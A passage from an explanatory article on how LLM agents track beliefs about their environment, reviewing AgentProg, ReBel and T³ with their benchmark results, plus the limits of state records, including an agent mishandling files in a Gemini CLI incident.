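Before it can run, the engine also needs a list of every possible state, the starting probabilities, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the chance of each observation in each state. These are easy to supply for two doors, but twenty yes-or-no facts about a disk give more than a million states. The probabilities must also be right. In the Gemini CLI incident, an engine that wrongly assumed a failed `move` leaves files in place would have assigned a higher probability to the move having worked after the empty listing,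 just as the agent presumably became more confident that it had.

### Predict, check and correct

AgentProg (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a phone agent that writes its plan as a program, with loops and variables but with instructions in ordinary language. While carrying out the plan, it keeps a text description of the phone's presumed state, including things the screen doesn't show.

The agent repeatedly states what should be true, compares this with the new screen and, if the two conflict, marks the old belief as invalid and tries to recover. For example, the agent may believe it is editing a contact and has filled in the name and email address. If the app crashes and the home screen appears, the agent drops the belief that the fields are filled, reopens the app and enters the details again. Without the check, it might look for a "Save" button that is no longer there.

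Tian and colleagues compared the full agent with versions that each lacked one component. The table shows success rates in per cent on AndroidWorld and on AW-Extend, a set of 19 longer tasks they added.

| Version | AndroidWorld | AW-Extend |
|---|---|---|
| Full AgentProg | 78.0 | 68.4 |
| No belief record | 53.9 | 35.1 |
| No pruning of finished branches from the history | 61.6 | 39.5 |
| No declared variables | 64.2 | 50.0 |
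| UI-TARS, an agent that keeps recent screenshots | 64.2 | 36.8 |

Removing the belief record lowered AgentProg's performance the most, leaving it worse than UI-TARS, a much simpler agent. Adding such a record to other agents might not help as much. AgentProg writes its plan before seeing most of the screens, so it probably depends more than other agents on noticing when the plan no longer fits.

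The complete system is also slow. On longer tasks that both agents completed, AgentProg took an average of 44 minutes and wrote about 180,000 tokens, while UI-TARS took 5 minutes and wrote about 3,000.

### Rewarding beliefs that later observations support

Reinforcement learning usually rewards an agent only for completing the task, so training can reinforce a false belief that happened to do no harm. ReBel, a method from Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, has the agent write its belief about a fixed set of facts before each action. The agent earns an extra reward based on the facts that the next observation can confirm or contradict:

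$$r_{\text{belief}} = \frac{\text{checkable facts on which belief and observation agree}}{\text{all checkable facts}}$$

If the agent believes a key is in a closed box, the software waits until the box is open, then credits or penalises the step at which the agent formed that belief. ReBel also changes how actions are evaluated in training by grouping moments from different attempts at which the agent wrote the same belief and comparing what happened after each action.

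The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared ReBel with GRPO, which here used only the final result. ReBel raised success from 72.8% to 93.2% in ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 75.1% in WebShop. A separate experiment in ALFWorld added the components one at a time, starting from a version of GRPO that had first imitated expert attempts:

| Training method | Success in ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| GRPO after imitation | 60.9% |
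| Also writes down its belief | 78.1% |
| Also compares actions taken under the same belief | 93.0% |
| Also earns a reward for correct beliefs | 96.9% |

The reward that gives the paper its title added only 3.9 points, or about five of the 128 test tasks, and results varied by about that much between training runs. Nearly all of the gain came from writing beliefs down and using them to compare actions, neither of which directly rewards the agent for being right about the room. ReBel also needs someone to choose the facts in advance, which is easier in a household game than on an ordinary computer.

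### Ending a training attempt when the agent is lost

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different training problem. An agent may ask several good questions, lose track of the answers, and then waste the rest of the attempt. Because the attempt fails, training can discourage the good questions too. The paper's method, T³, stops the attempt once the agent no longer seems to be making progress, so the wasted steps don't affect what it learns.

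The stopping rule depends on the task. When the agent has to guess a hidden number, software keeps a list of the numbers that fit all the feedback so far, and training stops the attempt if the agent guesses a number not on the list. In the task of identifying hidden logic circuits, the attempt ends after three turns that rule out no candidates. For film preferences, it ends when the agent's estimate moves away from the user's true preferences twice in a row. This last rule requires knowing the true preferences, which are available in training but not in real use.

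The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores with three reinforcement learning algorithms, first without T³ and then with it. Each score is the percentage of answers that were correct or, for film preferences, the percentage of estimates that were close enough.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden number | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Logic circuits | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
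| Film preferences | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Film recommendations | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

The largest gain, 41 points on film recommendations, is measured against a very low baseline. Ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered the model's score from 27.7%, so T³'s gain comes partly from preventing that decline and partly from further improvement.

Zou and colleagues also tried stopping attempts at random. On the circuits task with PPO, a 10% chance of stopping at each step raised the score from 61.7% to 69.0%, nearly half the gain from the proper rule. Some of the benefit therefore comes from shortening attempts, whether or not the agent is lost. A 50% chance cut the score to 13.2% because it ended most attempts before the agent could learn much.

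The hidden answer in these tasks never changes during an attempt. T³ may help an agent keep track of what it has learned, but the experiments don't show that it helps an agent track changes in its environment.

### Wrong records and unused ones

The main objection to all these methods is that a record can be wrong. A record that replaces the history can also make mistakes harder to correct. ReBel's prompt contains the previous belief, the last two actions and the current observation, so an agent that misread something ten steps ago can't reread it. Software can catch some bad entries, as Trace2Env does by checking changes against rules, but an entry can obey every rule and still be false. The Belief-State Engine flags an observation that is impossible under its model, but not one that fits a false belief.

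A correct record may also fail to change what the model does. Qwen3-8B kept trying to move locked files even when given an accurate table of the locks. On StateMemBench, Qwen3.5-9B gave the answer that ignores the change in 64% of cases with StateMem, compared with 66% with the full history. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem reduced this rate from 64% to 49%. These figures include both cases where the store was wrong and cases where the model misused it, but the larger model benefited more from the same method.

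It may also matter when the model receives the record. In grid worlds, Okcu and colleagues found that an agent's preference for one action sharpened around a particular point in its reasoning, and its reported uncertainty fell near that point. If other agents decide in a similar way, a correction after that point may come too late, though the experiment didn't test this.

A record can show which entries are old and which the agent only inferred, even though it can't include a silent change until somebody looks. The agent then knows what to check before doing something it can't undo. In the Gemini CLI incident, an entry such as "`project` exists (inferred from `mkdir`, not seen)" would have given the agent a reason to look for the folder before moving any files, though the agent would still have had to act on it.
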